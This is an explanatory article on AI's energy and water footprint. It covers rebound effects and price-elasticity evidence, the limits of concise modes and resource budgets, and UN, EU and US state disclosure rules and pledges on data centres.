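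Counts of chatbot prompts also leave out much AI use. Social networks use AI to choose posts and advertisements, shops to recommend products, and banks to look for fraud. Each decision takes very little energy, but companies make enormous numbers of them, many on the same kinds of servers as chatbots. Businesses also send requests directly to AI models from their own software, and these don't count as ChatGPT prompts. If 10 million developers used coding agents at Bahi's rate for 250 days a year, the agents would need over 5 TWh.

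Some of the electricity may power idle servers that companies keep ready for busy periods. The total could also be wrong, since analysts have to guess how heavily AI servers are used, but the error would have to be enormous to explain the gap. Training, experiments and the AI inside feeds and advertising probably made up most of the difference in 2025, and agents have probably become more important since. No public data separate these uses well enough to be sure.

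Jens Gröger of the Öko-Institut objected to this kind of scaling-up when the report came out. Glismann reports that Gröger called single academic case studies unsuitable for estimating the electricity used to generate billions of text answers and images a day. Gröger also blamed AI providers, which he said publish hardly any data.

His objection is strongest for images and video. Luccioni's and Delavande's teams measured downloadable models under test conditions, and nobody knows how closely these resemble the systems most people use. The objection is weaker for ordinary chat replies, because five estimates made in different ways agree fairly well. But the UN scientists multiply a value for one short reply from one older model by the total number of prompts ChatGPT receives, which include long and difficult ones.

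Gröger's objection applies to the claim that ChatGPT uses 383 GWh a year, a figure that could easily be several times too low. It doesn't affect the worldwide totals for data centres, because they don't depend on any of these per-request figures. Google's study shows that a company can measure the energy used per request for its own service. Companies would need to publish the mean as well as the median, and include reasoning, images, video and agents, for such measurements to be useful in calculating totals.

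## Will more efficient AI reduce the total?

Engineers keep finding ways to run AI on less electricity, such as shrinking models, running small ones on phones instead of in data centres, and designing special chips. Aczel and colleagues want more of this but doubt it will reduce the total, because people will use AI more as it gets cheaper and faster. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it outweighs the saving.

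The English economist William Stanley Jevons made the argument about coal in 1865. As *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) summarises it, better steam engines raised total coal consumption by making coal more attractive and opening up new uses for it. Jevons gave the example of Scottish ironmakers, who cut the coal needed to make a ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, yet whose total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Their iron output must have grown to about 30 times its former level, or more.

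Cheaper iron can't explain all of that growth. Railways and steamships spread in the same years, and their builders would have wanted far more iron even at the old price. It is similarly hard to tell how much lower prices have increased AI use, because models have become better at the same time.

### When does efficiency backfire?

Price elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose that the energy and the price per request both fall by a factor k, and that the elasticity is a constant e. People then make k^e times as many requests, and each uses 1/k as much energy, so:

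new total energy = old total energy × k^(e−1)

The total rises only if e is greater than 1. These are the results of a tenfold improvement (k = 10):

| Elasticity (e) | Number of requests | Total energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 68% less | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much | 340% |

The last column shows the share of the expected 90% saving that extra use cancels. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) uses the same measure and reviews estimates for whole economies. In one simulation, a 5% efficiency gain in every sector led to a rebound of 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run. A study of Spain found a long-run rebound of 87%. Energy use still fell in both cases, so Aczel and colleagues go too far when they write that greater efficiency is "normally associated with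 an increase in overall consumption".

The formula also assumes that the price falls as fast as energy use, but electricity is a small part of what AI costs. Suppose a company pays $30,000 for an H100 chip, uses it for five years and buys electricity at 8 cents per kWh. The chip costs $6,000 a year, and the electricity for it and its share of the server and cooling costs about $1,000. Halving the electricity would lower the combined cost by only 7%, which wouldn't attract many new requests. Software that answers a request in half the chip time would halve both costs, so rebound is a bigger risk with faster software than with better cooling.

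### How fast is AI becoming more efficient?

The best measurement is from a Google study, which reported that the energy used by a median text prompt in its Gemini app fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Most of the fall came from changes to the models and software, and part of it may reflect a switch to smaller models. Chips improve more slowly. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) quotes Google as saying that its fourth-generation AI chip was 2.7 times as energy-efficient as the third, released a few years earlier.

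There is much more evidence about prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. That is a fall of about 750-fold, while the average rate would give about 47-fold over 18 months. The decline slows over time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

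Economists who study the prices charged for AI models find smaller falls. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines about 21,000 posted prices with benchmark scores.

| Estimate | What stays the same | Fall in price per year |
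|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | benchmark score | 92% |
| Zhang and colleagues | capability, speed and other features | 71% |
| Zhu | capability | 40% (10–59%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | nothing: the average price buyers paid | 17% |

The first two rows show prices per benchmark question and per token. Most buyers care about the price of a completed task, and Zhu could not establish that this price, adjusted for quality, had fallen. A newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens to finish the job.

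None of these figures measures energy use. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early declines may be steep because companies can charge a premium for a new capability only until competitors catch up. A reader of their article pointed out that investors cover AI companies' losses, so some low prices are subsidized. Prices can also miss energy savings. Zhang and colleagues found that developers rarely change a model's list price after release, even though they may learn to run it on less electricity.

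*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate efficiency from the other causes of falling AI prices. It looked only at models that anyone can download, where competition keeps profit margins thin, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining gain in efficiency was about threefold a year.

A rough check gives a similar answer. A November 2026 summary on Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Gartner expects the electricity used by AI servers to grow by about 65% a year between 2025 and 2027. If both figures are right, the energy needed for a given amount of agent work is falling nearly threefold a year. That is very fast but far from 13-fold, and total electricity use is still rising.

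### Do lower prices or better models drive demand?

By mid-2025 about 700 million people used ChatGPT, according to Aczel and colleagues, and they sent an average of about 26 messages a week each. Most paid nothing, and subscribers paid a fixed monthly fee, so an extra message was free. Cheaper computing affects them indirectly, when a company raises its free limits or adds AI to a product they already use. Google has added AI to search, where more than a billion people a day now come across it.

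Software developers usually pay by the token, and their use has grown much faster. Zhang and colleagues report that the OpenRouter marketplace handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000 times as many. OpenRouter became more popular over that period, but its volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports across all its products. Requests have also become larger. Coding agents averaged 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October.

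Lower prices can't explain growth on this scale. The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid fell by about 40% over the period, so demand would need an elasticity of around 19 to account for the increase. Adjusting the price for quality brings this down to about 3, which is still much higher than researchers have found:

- Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated an elasticity just above 1 by tracking daily price differences between companies that sell the same model.
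- Zhang and colleagues put it at about 0.7 for a single version of a model, though they think the true figure may be higher.
- *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. It noted signs of a Jevons effect among some very cheap models but did not test for cause and effect.

These figures describe individual models or sellers. When one seller cuts its price, many of its new customers come from rivals, so total demand for AI should respond less to price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely across the market.

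Quality seems to matter much more to buyers than price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another gets about 15 times its share of tokens. A developer would have to cut its price roughly 50-fold to gain as much. Demirer and colleagues found that buyers paid about the same average price per token even as the price of any given level of intelligence fell sharply, because they moved to better models. In the later journal version of their study, quoted in the blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, they write that firms are "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall".

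Growth that comes from better models is not a rebound, because it would happen even if AI were no more efficient. In practice, it is hard to separate from growth caused by efficiency, as coding agents show. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, reading 118,000 tokens would have cost about $3.50 at its list price, and an agent may take dozens of such steps to finish a task. At the median price of 73 cents per million tokens in *State of AI*, the same step costs about 9 cents. Few people would use agents at the old price. But GPT-4 couldn't read that much text at once and wasn't reliable enough to work alone for long, so a price cut alone would not have created the market for agents either.

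Short-run studies miss this kind of change, since they measure how existing customers react to a price and not what people invent because computing is cheap. So the long-run elasticity could be above 1. On present evidence, though, better models and the new uses they allow explain more of the growth than lower prices do. If so, efficiency gains are still worth having, because the total would rise even faster without them.

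Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. While customers are waiting for capacity, a company that halves the chip time per request will use the freed chips to serve more requests. In the near term, total electricity use therefore depends on how many chips companies can install and power, and the rebound is close to 100% whatever the elasticity.

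### Why did efficiency hold electricity use down in the 2010s?

In Eric Masanet's study, data-centre computing grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use barely rose. *The environmental impact of ICT* reports a similar pattern, apparently for 2015 to 2022, with data centres' workload growing by 340% and their energy use by 20 to 70%. Because electricity use rose in both cases, the rebound would have been more than 100% if cheaper computing had caused all the new demand. The true rebound was probably smaller, because much of that demand came from things like video streaming and smartphones, which people would have wanted anyway.

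Some of those savings can't be repeated. In an old data centre, cooling and other overheads might double the electricity use. Moving the work to a modern one, where overheads add only 10%, saves 45%. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save only 9% of what's left. Many old servers also sat idle most of the time, whereas companies have a strong incentive to keep expensive AI chips busy.

Computing is also growing much faster now. Sixfold growth in eight years is about 25% a year, which engineers could offset by cutting the energy per unit of computing by a fifth each year. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Keeping electricity use flat that year would have required cutting the energy per unit of computing by over 60%.

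*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* adds that demand for earlier kinds of computing tended to level off. A person can watch only so many hours of video, and sharper pictures eventually stop being worthwhile. Reasoning models have no such obvious limit, since they often give better answers when they compute for longer, and agents can work while nobody is watching. Cost is still a limit, because someone has to think the better answer is worth paying for.

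*Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a 2022 study, from before ChatGPT's release, in which Meta's researchers found that the company's electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, as staff found new uses for AI. Still, Google's 33-fold efficiency improvement shows that AI software had plenty of waste left.

### Would resource budgets work?

Aczel and colleagues want policies to combine efficiency with "resource budgets", such as caps on tokens, kilowatt-hours or hours of use of GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. They also want routine tasks to be tried first with small models or simple retrieval. They describe the budgets only in general terms, and the choice of unit matters a great deal.

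Tokens are the easiest to count, because they already appear on customers' bills. But a token from a large model takes far more energy than one from a small model, so a company could stay within its token budget and still use more electricity by switching to a bigger model. A cap on GPU-hours has a similar flaw. An H100 can draw about twice as much power as the chips that trained GPT-3, so the same number of hours can use about twice the electricity.

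Kilowatt-hours are the best of the three units, since they measure the electricity itself. But a cap in kilowatt-hours would count a kWh in Indonesia the same as one in Switzerland, though by the report's figures the Indonesian one emits about 18 times as much carbon. Data centre operators could apply such a cap with their existing meters, but most of their customers could not, because AI companies don't tell them how much electricity their requests use.

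A fixed cap on kWh solves the problem Jevons described. After a tenfold efficiency gain, it would allow at most ten times as many requests. With an elasticity of 1.5, people would want 32 times as many, so the cap would hold the total down. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would want only 3.2 times as many, and the cap would have no effect.

But the cap would have to cover nearly everyone. OpenRouter's customers can switch to another company's model by changing one line of code, so limiting one provider would mostly send its business to competitors. A national cap could push data centres abroad, perhaps to countries with dirtier grids. A cap would also apply equally to a hospital's requests and a spammer's, unless regulators decide who gets the electricity or let companies trade their allowances.

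Budgets make more sense inside an organisation that wants to control its own use, though the savings may be modest. Aczel and colleagues calculate that shortening ChatGPT's replies by about 30% would save 87 to 98 GWh a year, roughly 0.1% of the electricity they attribute to AI in 2025.

Governments could instead raise the price of AI. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the token, accepts that the tax might reduce the extra demand that cheaper AI creates. But its main concerns are unemployment and inequality, and it suggests waiting until AI is transforming economic growth, so its proposal is weak as environmental policy. A tax on electricity or carbon would target the environmental harm more directly. But electricity is only about a seventh of the cost in the H100 example, so even a 50% tax on it would raise the cost of computing by about 7%. If demand responds as weakly to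 price as the short-run studies suggest, AI use would hardly fall, though companies would have more reason to choose efficient chips and cleaner power.

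## What does the report recommend, and what has been done since?

Aczel and colleagues base their advice on six principles: transparency, efficiency by design, equity and justice, responsibility for hardware from the mine to the scrapyard, global cooperation, and sustainable use. Sustainable use means choosing a smaller model, or an ordinary web search, when that is good enough. Few people would object to principles this broad, so the demands on particular groups matter more:

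| Group | What the report asks of it |
|---|---|
| AI developers | Publish the energy use and footprints of each model and type of task. Make short answers and low-resolution video the default. |
| Governments | Require this disclosure. Plan for AI's electricity demand. Steer data centres away from water-stressed and high-carbon regions. |
| Investors | Check a project's footprints before financing it, and expect companies to disclose them. |
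| Users and organisations | Use the lightest tool that does the job, and set budgets for energy or tokens. |

The call for disclosure is the most useful recommendation, because many of the doubts about energy per request come from figures that companies have but don't publish. Under the proposal, a company would report training separately from everyday use, with a figure for each type of task, such as text, images and video. It would also calculate the footprints twice, once using the local electricity supply and once using the world average.

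Mistral, a French AI company, showed in July 2025 that a developer can do much of this. It reported that a 400-token answer from its assistant emits 1.14 grams of CO2e and consumes 45 millilitres of water. The UN scientists' figure of 0.42 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt comes to about 0.18 grams at the world-average carbon intensity. But Mistral's study also counted the manufacture of servers, so readers would need figures produced by a common method to tell which model is cleaner.

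The advice on siting is harder to follow, because avoiding high-carbon regions can mean choosing hydropower, which has a large water footprint. Aczel and colleagues give no rule for settling such trade-offs. Planners could reasonably give most weight to the water a data centre takes from the local supply, since a new customer barely affects evaporation from existing hydropower reservoirs.

### How much would a "concise mode" save?

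The report's worked example of a low-energy default is a chatbot that gives shorter answers. Aczel and colleagues assume that a "concise mode" would cut the number of tokens by about 30% and the energy per prompt by about 25%. They apply this to 16 to 18 billion prompts a week at 0.42 Wh each:

- 16 billion × 52 weeks × 0.42 Wh × 0.25 = 87 GWh a year
- 18 billion × 52 weeks × 0.42 Wh × 0.25 = 98 GWh a year

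The report compares this with the household electricity use of 672,000 to 756,000 people in Sub-Saharan Africa. But divided among ChatGPT's 700 million users, it is 125 to 140 Wh per person per year, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for 12 to 14 hours.

The saving is also only about 0.1% of the 93 TWh that the report attributes to AI in 2025. The report projects that data centres' consumption will grow by an average of almost 100 TWh a year up to 2030, so the saving would offset about eight hours of growth. Even that would disappear if people sent a third more prompts because the shorter answers left something out.

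Operators could save at least 16 times as much energy as concise mode by cutting what cooling and other infrastructure use by 1%. Gartner estimated that use at 159 TWh in 2025, so the cut would save 1.6 TWh. Lowering the default resolution of AI video could also save more than concise mode. In the report's more demanding scenario, AI video uses 1.4 TWh a year, and halving the height and width of every clip would save about 1.3 TWh, though many people would probably switch back to the sharper picture.

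Concise mode is still worth having because it takes almost no resources to offer and many people would prefer shorter answers. The savings are tiny compared with the projected doubling of electricity use, though they might be larger for reasoning models and agents, which produce far more text.

### Does the report go easy on big technology companies?

Glismann reports that Jens Gröger of the Öko-Institut complained that the study doesn't name the companies profiting from the AI boom, "especially Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft", or propose ways to limit their power or hold them responsible. Instead, in his view, it gives software developers and consumers tips on reducing their own footprints.

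The report names Google and Microsoft as owners of disputed data centres, so the claim that it names no companies is not literally true. But its recommendations name no company, and it doesn't examine how much a few firms gain from the boom or how they influence the rules.

The report's final chapter gives duties to eight groups, only one of which is users. Aczel and colleagues give developers "direct responsibility" for how they design and run models and what they disclose. They want governments to make disclosure mandatory, and they ask investors to press for it too.

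Gröger is right about power, though. The report proposes no penalties for companies that refuse to disclose, no limit on how much companies may build, and no changes to competition law or taxes. Its resource budgets come closest to a limit, but the final chapter lets organisations set their own. A government could follow nearly all the report's advice and still let the same few companies build as much as they liked, provided they published their figures and chose suitable sites.

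### What did the UN Secretary-General ask for?

At London Climate Action Week on 23 June 2026, less than three weeks after the report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up its call for disclosure. He asked AI companies to publish the carbon, water and land footprints of their data centres and to run all the centres on renewable power by 2030. He also launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, which is meant to make companies' figures public and comparable. According to United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026), the report inspired the announcement.

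Kaveh Madani called the initiative "a gift" to the industry. He said it gave companies a chance to correct "wrong perceptions", which he blamed on disinformation campaigns against AI. The title of his institute's press release earlier that month was less friendly to the industry.

The initiative is weaker than what the report recommends, because Aczel and colleagues want disclosure to be mandatory and a Secretary-General can only ask for it. The university's announcement doesn't name any company that had joined, or give a reporting format or a date for the first disclosures.

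The target for renewable power is very ambitious. *'It is time to come clean'* (St. John, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres currently get about 30% of their electricity from coal, 27% from renewables, 26% from gas and 15% from nuclear. Based on the UN University's totals, meeting the target would require renewables to grow from about 121 TWh to 945 TWh in five years, almost eightfold. The agency expects renewables to meet roughly half of the growth in demand, which would bring their share to about 39% in 2030.

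Guterres's target of "renewable" power leaves out nuclear, a low-carbon source that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all buying, but includes hydropower and bioenergy, the two sources with the largest water footprints. A company could therefore meet the target in ways that Aczel and colleagues specifically warn against. A target for low-carbon power, with a separate limit on local water use, would fit their findings better.

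### How did the companies answer?

Executives at the largest companies generally say they favour transparency, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, said shortly before Guterres's announcement that every company building data centres should disclose its footprint, and that Amazon would love to see a single standard. Yet when Alex de Vries-Gao ranked four companies by how much they disclose, Amazon came last:

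| Company (most open first) | What it publishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | strong energy-efficiency data, and the water used to generate its electricity | its 2026 report was not yet out |
| Google (joint second) | strong energy-efficiency data | a companywide figure for water efficiency, and water used for electricity |
| Microsoft (joint second) | water and power data for individual sites, for the first time | water used for electricity |
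| Amazon | the best water-efficiency figure of the four | its total electricity use, and water used for electricity |

The ranking measures companies' openness, not their environmental performance. Google says a worldwide average for water would hide its efforts to avoid using water where it is scarce. That is a reasonable argument for publishing local figures, but a company can publish both local figures and an average. De Vries-Gao calculated from Google's own data that the company would rank last on water efficiency.

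Meta's 2025 data is especially useful for judging the UN University's approach. In it, generating electricity used about 24 times as much water as the company's data centres used on site. Research by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put the ratio for all American data centres at about 12. Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, a water research organisation, told Axios it was "probably not totally fair" to hold technology companies responsible for water used by power stations. But he thought the question was legitimate, because it could push the companies towards wind and solar power.

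Boris Gamazaychikov, who advises businesses on AI's environmental effects, said competition and the stock market made companies reluctant to share information. He expected pressure from their business customers to achieve more than regulation would in the near future.

### A climate pledge without most of big tech

On 16 November 2026, Türkiye, host of the COP31 climate talks, launched the Antalya AI Pledge with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies. The pledge gave governments and companies another chance to promise more openness. It covers cleaner power and hardware, responsible design and purchasing, measurement of environmental impacts, and support for using AI against climate change in poorer countries.

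*COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reported that the pledge began with 90 endorsements, only nine of them from countries. South Korea was the only one of those countries with a large AI industry, and Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse the pledge. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia didn't answer questions about it. Amazon wouldn't discuss the pledge and instead mentioned a new target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. The target limits emissions per kWh, so Amazon's total emissions from electricity would still rise if its electricity use grew more than about 2.9-fold over that period.

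The absent companies seem to have had little to fear from COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*. According to its text, its objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations". Countries can choose further commitments in an annex, but even under the one on disclosure, they only "progressively request" data from AI providers. The electricity commitment is stronger, because countries that choose it agree to progressively require zero- or low-emission power. Unlike Guterres's target, that could include nuclear power.

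ITU (2026) says yearly tracking until 2030 will ensure accountability. But the pledge only invites signatories to review their collective progress, so a company that did nothing might go unnoticed. Haberler (2026) reported that the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels found too few safeguards on energy use and dependence on fossil fuels. The group feared that the pledge would give big technology companies a green seal of approval.

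Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, was blunter than the text he was promoting, saying AI companies' "licence to operate is already on thin ice" in many countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Framework launched at COP31 to 'make AI part of the climate solution'* (2026). ITU is still talking to the large companies and will accept signatures until the next climate talks, at the end of 2027.

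France, ITU and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had already launched a similar effort, the Coalition for Sustainable AI, in 2025. UNEP reported that the coalition had more than 90 members, including 37 companies.

### What must companies disclose by law?

Binding rules exist, but most of what companies disclose under them goes to officials or utilities. These are some of the main examples:

| Law | What companies must disclose | Who receives it | What the public can't see |
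|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | electricity, water, reused heat and renewable power at each large data centre | the European Commission or national governments | figures for individual sites |
| EU AI Act | the known or estimated energy use of a general-purpose AI model | the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | the documentation |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) | similar grid requests elsewhere in the state, and backup generators | the utility and the grid operator | individual companies' plans |
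| Minnesota's 2025 data centre law | plans for very large water use | the state's natural resources department | plans below the threshold |

None of them requires what the UN scientists want most, which is public figures for each model and task.

#### Europe's data centre database

The EU's reporting rules apply to data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, according to White & Case's *Data centres and energy consumption*. That is small by current standards; a large AI site can be several hundred times bigger. Operators had to submit their first reports by 15 September 2024 and now report every year. Their reports cover whole buildings, so they don't show how much of the electricity is used for AI.

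The 2023 directive required governments to make operators publish this information, except for trade secrets. A more detailed 2024 regulation then made everything about individual data centres confidential. The Commission publishes only combined figures, so someone who lives beside a data centre in Frankfurt can't look up how much water it uses.

Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had pushed for the secrecy clause. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* reported that the two had proposed identical amendments and that the Commission copied them into the regulation. The clause is meant to block disclosure even in response to formal requests under the EU's access rules or the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives people a right to environmental information.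 Legal experts told Schmidt and Joyner that it could break EU transparency rules.

In May 2026 members of the European Parliament, including Alexandra Geese of Germany and Lynn Boylan of Ireland, asked the Commission to drop the clause, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. Technology companies say the clause protects their business interests. Detailed data on a site's power use could help rivals estimate its computing capacity, but yearly water use reveals much less. Microsoft's decision to publish water and power data for individual sites suggests that it can accept some disclosure. The Dalles now also releases Google's water records.

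The European Commission has also been working on a label that would rate each data centre. Its March draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), bases the energy rating on how much electricity a data centre uses for every kWh that reaches its computing equipment. Class A requires 1.15 kWh or less, and class C allows up to 1.35 kWh.

Such a rating rewards efficient cooling but doesn't reflect size. A data centre with 100 megawatts of servers running constantly could get an A while using about 1,000 GWh a year, and one with 10 megawatts could get a C while using 118 GWh. The label would help compare two buildings that do the same work, but a town would also need to know the totals.

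Countries then disagreed over whether nuclear power should improve a data centre's rating. Techzine's *EU data center sustainability label delayed over nuclear controversy* reported that the European Commission had postponed the label, which was due to apply from August 2027. The Commission published a revised draft on 2 July 2026, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres* reported that month that the renewable energy calculation might include nuclear, and that the Commission expected to adopt the rules within weeks. The Commission has also paid for a study that could lead to minimum performance standards, which data centres would have to meet.

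#### Energy in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. If they don't know it, they can estimate it from the amount of computing they used. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on these models.

On the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers report training energy in megawatt-hours. For everyday use, they report the amount of computation in a benchmark, not electricity. This is a serious gap, because everyday use probably takes more energy than training. The AI Act also doesn't require them to report the water or land footprint, and they don't have to publish the energy figure.

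Developers of many open models are exempt from this documentation requirement, unless their models are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act. Some of these developers have still disclosed more than their competitors, as Meta did about training Llama 3.1.

One set of EU rules covers the electricity used by buildings and the other covers models, so officials could learn a lot by combining them. But neither law requires companies to say which model ran in which building, and a developer may rent computers in several countries.

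#### Standards for measuring the footprint

More disclosure won't help much if companies measure different things. In February 2026 ITU published L.1801, which it describes as the first international guidelines for measuring AI's full environmental footprint. The Antalya pledge refers to them, but companies don't have to follow them. The engineers' association IEEE has been developing its own standard, P7100.

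A standard for comparing chatbots fairly would have to specify whether to include idle servers, cooling, training and chip manufacturing, and whether companies should report a mean or a median. In Google's study of Gemini, a narrower method of counting would have more than halved the result.

### American states and the politics of electricity bills

In the United States, state governments have made many of the rules on data centres, and they have often been more concerned with electricity bills and blackouts than with carbon. Texas requires anyone who wants to connect a site of 75 megawatts or more to tell the utility about similar requests elsewhere in the state. This should help the grid operator judge how many of the projects in the enormous queue for connections are likely to be built. Large users that connect from 2026 must also be able to cut their demand in an emergency.

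Minnesota's law requires a developer planning to use more than 100 million gallons (379 million litres) of water a year to consult the state before applying for a permit. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year would be well above that threshold at Google's average rate of water use for cooling, but far below it at Amazon's. The law therefore gives companies a reason to save water on site.

California's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025 that would have made data centres report their water use to their suppliers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements before understanding how they would affect businesses and consumers. But without reporting, it is hard to know how much water the industry uses.

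Politicians have responded more to electricity bills. When a utility builds power stations and lines for a data centre, it normally spreads the cost over many years and many customers. If the data centre closes early or uses less power than it requested, households may have to pay for equipment they don't need. The Antalya pledge touches on this problem with the phrase "appropriately allocating infrastructure costs".

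Virginia's regulator decided in November 2025 that, from 2027, Dominion's new customers of 25 megawatts or more must commit to 14 years of minimum payments. They will pay for at least 85% of the power line capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generating capacity. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 40 will still pay for 85 megawatts of lines and 60 of generation. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that puts data centres using more than 20 megawatts in a separate customer class, so that regulators can charge them for the costs they cause.

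Rules like these may also protect the environment a little, because a company that has to pay for unused capacity is less likely to ask for a gas plant it doesn't need. But they don't require anyone to publish carbon or water figures.

Georgia's voters had already shown in November 2025 that electricity bills could decide elections, when they elected two Democrats to the commission that sets their rates after a campaign about rising prices. In the 2026 midterms, candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills and blamed data centres for them, according to a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong federal legislation on AI had become much more likely.

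Any such law would need President Trump's signature, and it might not deal with data centres at all. The elections will probably do more for rules on who pays for power lines and power stations than for the disclosure the UN scientists want, because voters see their electricity bills but very few know a data centre's water or carbon footprint.
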